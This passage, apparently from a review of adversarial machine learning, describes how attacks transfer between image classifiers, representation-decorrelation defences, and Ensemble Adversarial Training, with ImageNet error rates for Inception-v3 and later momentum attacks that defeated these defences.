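This supports the view that similar representations contribute to transfer. Unlike DVERGE's, the penalty involves no adversarial examples, but it removes only linear relations, so the two networks could still use the same information in ways that a regression cannot detect. Wiedeman and Wang suspect that the penalty works by making the networks learn different non-robust features, in which case the representation and feature accounts would make the same prediction here. When they trained pairs further with a simplified DVERGE, transfer fell lower for decorrelated pairs than for pairs that started from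 ordinary training.

Wiedeman and Wang tested a joint attack on a different system, an autoencoder whose middle layers split into two decorrelated paths, each producing its own reconstruction of the image. A classifier then labelled both reconstructions. Attacks computed on both paths at once succeeded less often than attacks on an ordinary autoencoder, but they counted an image as correct if either reconstruction received the right label, and a user would not know which of the two to trust. Accuracy still fell as the attacks grew stronger, and Wiedeman and Wang say their method doesn't guarantee robustness.

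### Training one model on other models' examples

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* protects a single network, rather than an ensemble, against adversarial examples made on other networks. Networks trained with ordinary one-step adversarial training had learned to mask their gradients, which made the training examples weak. The new method therefore took some of the examples from other networks that were already trained and fixed, so the network being trained could not influence their gradients. Half the images in each batch were adversarial, and the training program chose at random whether to compute them on the current network or on one of the fixed ones.

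The researchers tested the result on ImageNet with 20 attacks transferred from networks not used in training. The table gives Inception-v3's error rates (%) at a perturbation budget of 16/256.

| Source of training examples | Unaltered images | Most effective transferred attack | One-step white-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0 | 51.2 | 69.6 |
| The network itself | 22.0 | 40.8 | 26.6 |
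| Itself and two others | 23.6 | 34.0 | 30.0 |
| Itself and three others | 24.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 |

With two other sources, the most effective transferred attack added about 10 points to the ordinary error rate, compared with 29 for the undefended network. Adding a third source hardly helped against transferred attacks and made the one-step white-box attack more successful. White-box attacks that took repeated steps, or began with a small random step, worked about as well as they had on the network trained only on its own examples. The method thus reduced the weaknesses the network shared with others much more than its weaknesses overall.

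The 20 attacks reflected what was available in 2017. One-step FGSM was the most effective of them, because iterated attacks transferred poorly at the time. The paper's theoretical guarantee also covers only future attacks that are not much stronger, on average, than those used in training. Stronger attacks using momentum and input transformations soon followed. Dong and colleagues tested a momentum attack on four source models against eight defences, including networks trained by this method. On average, it succeeded more than twice as often as a one-step attack.
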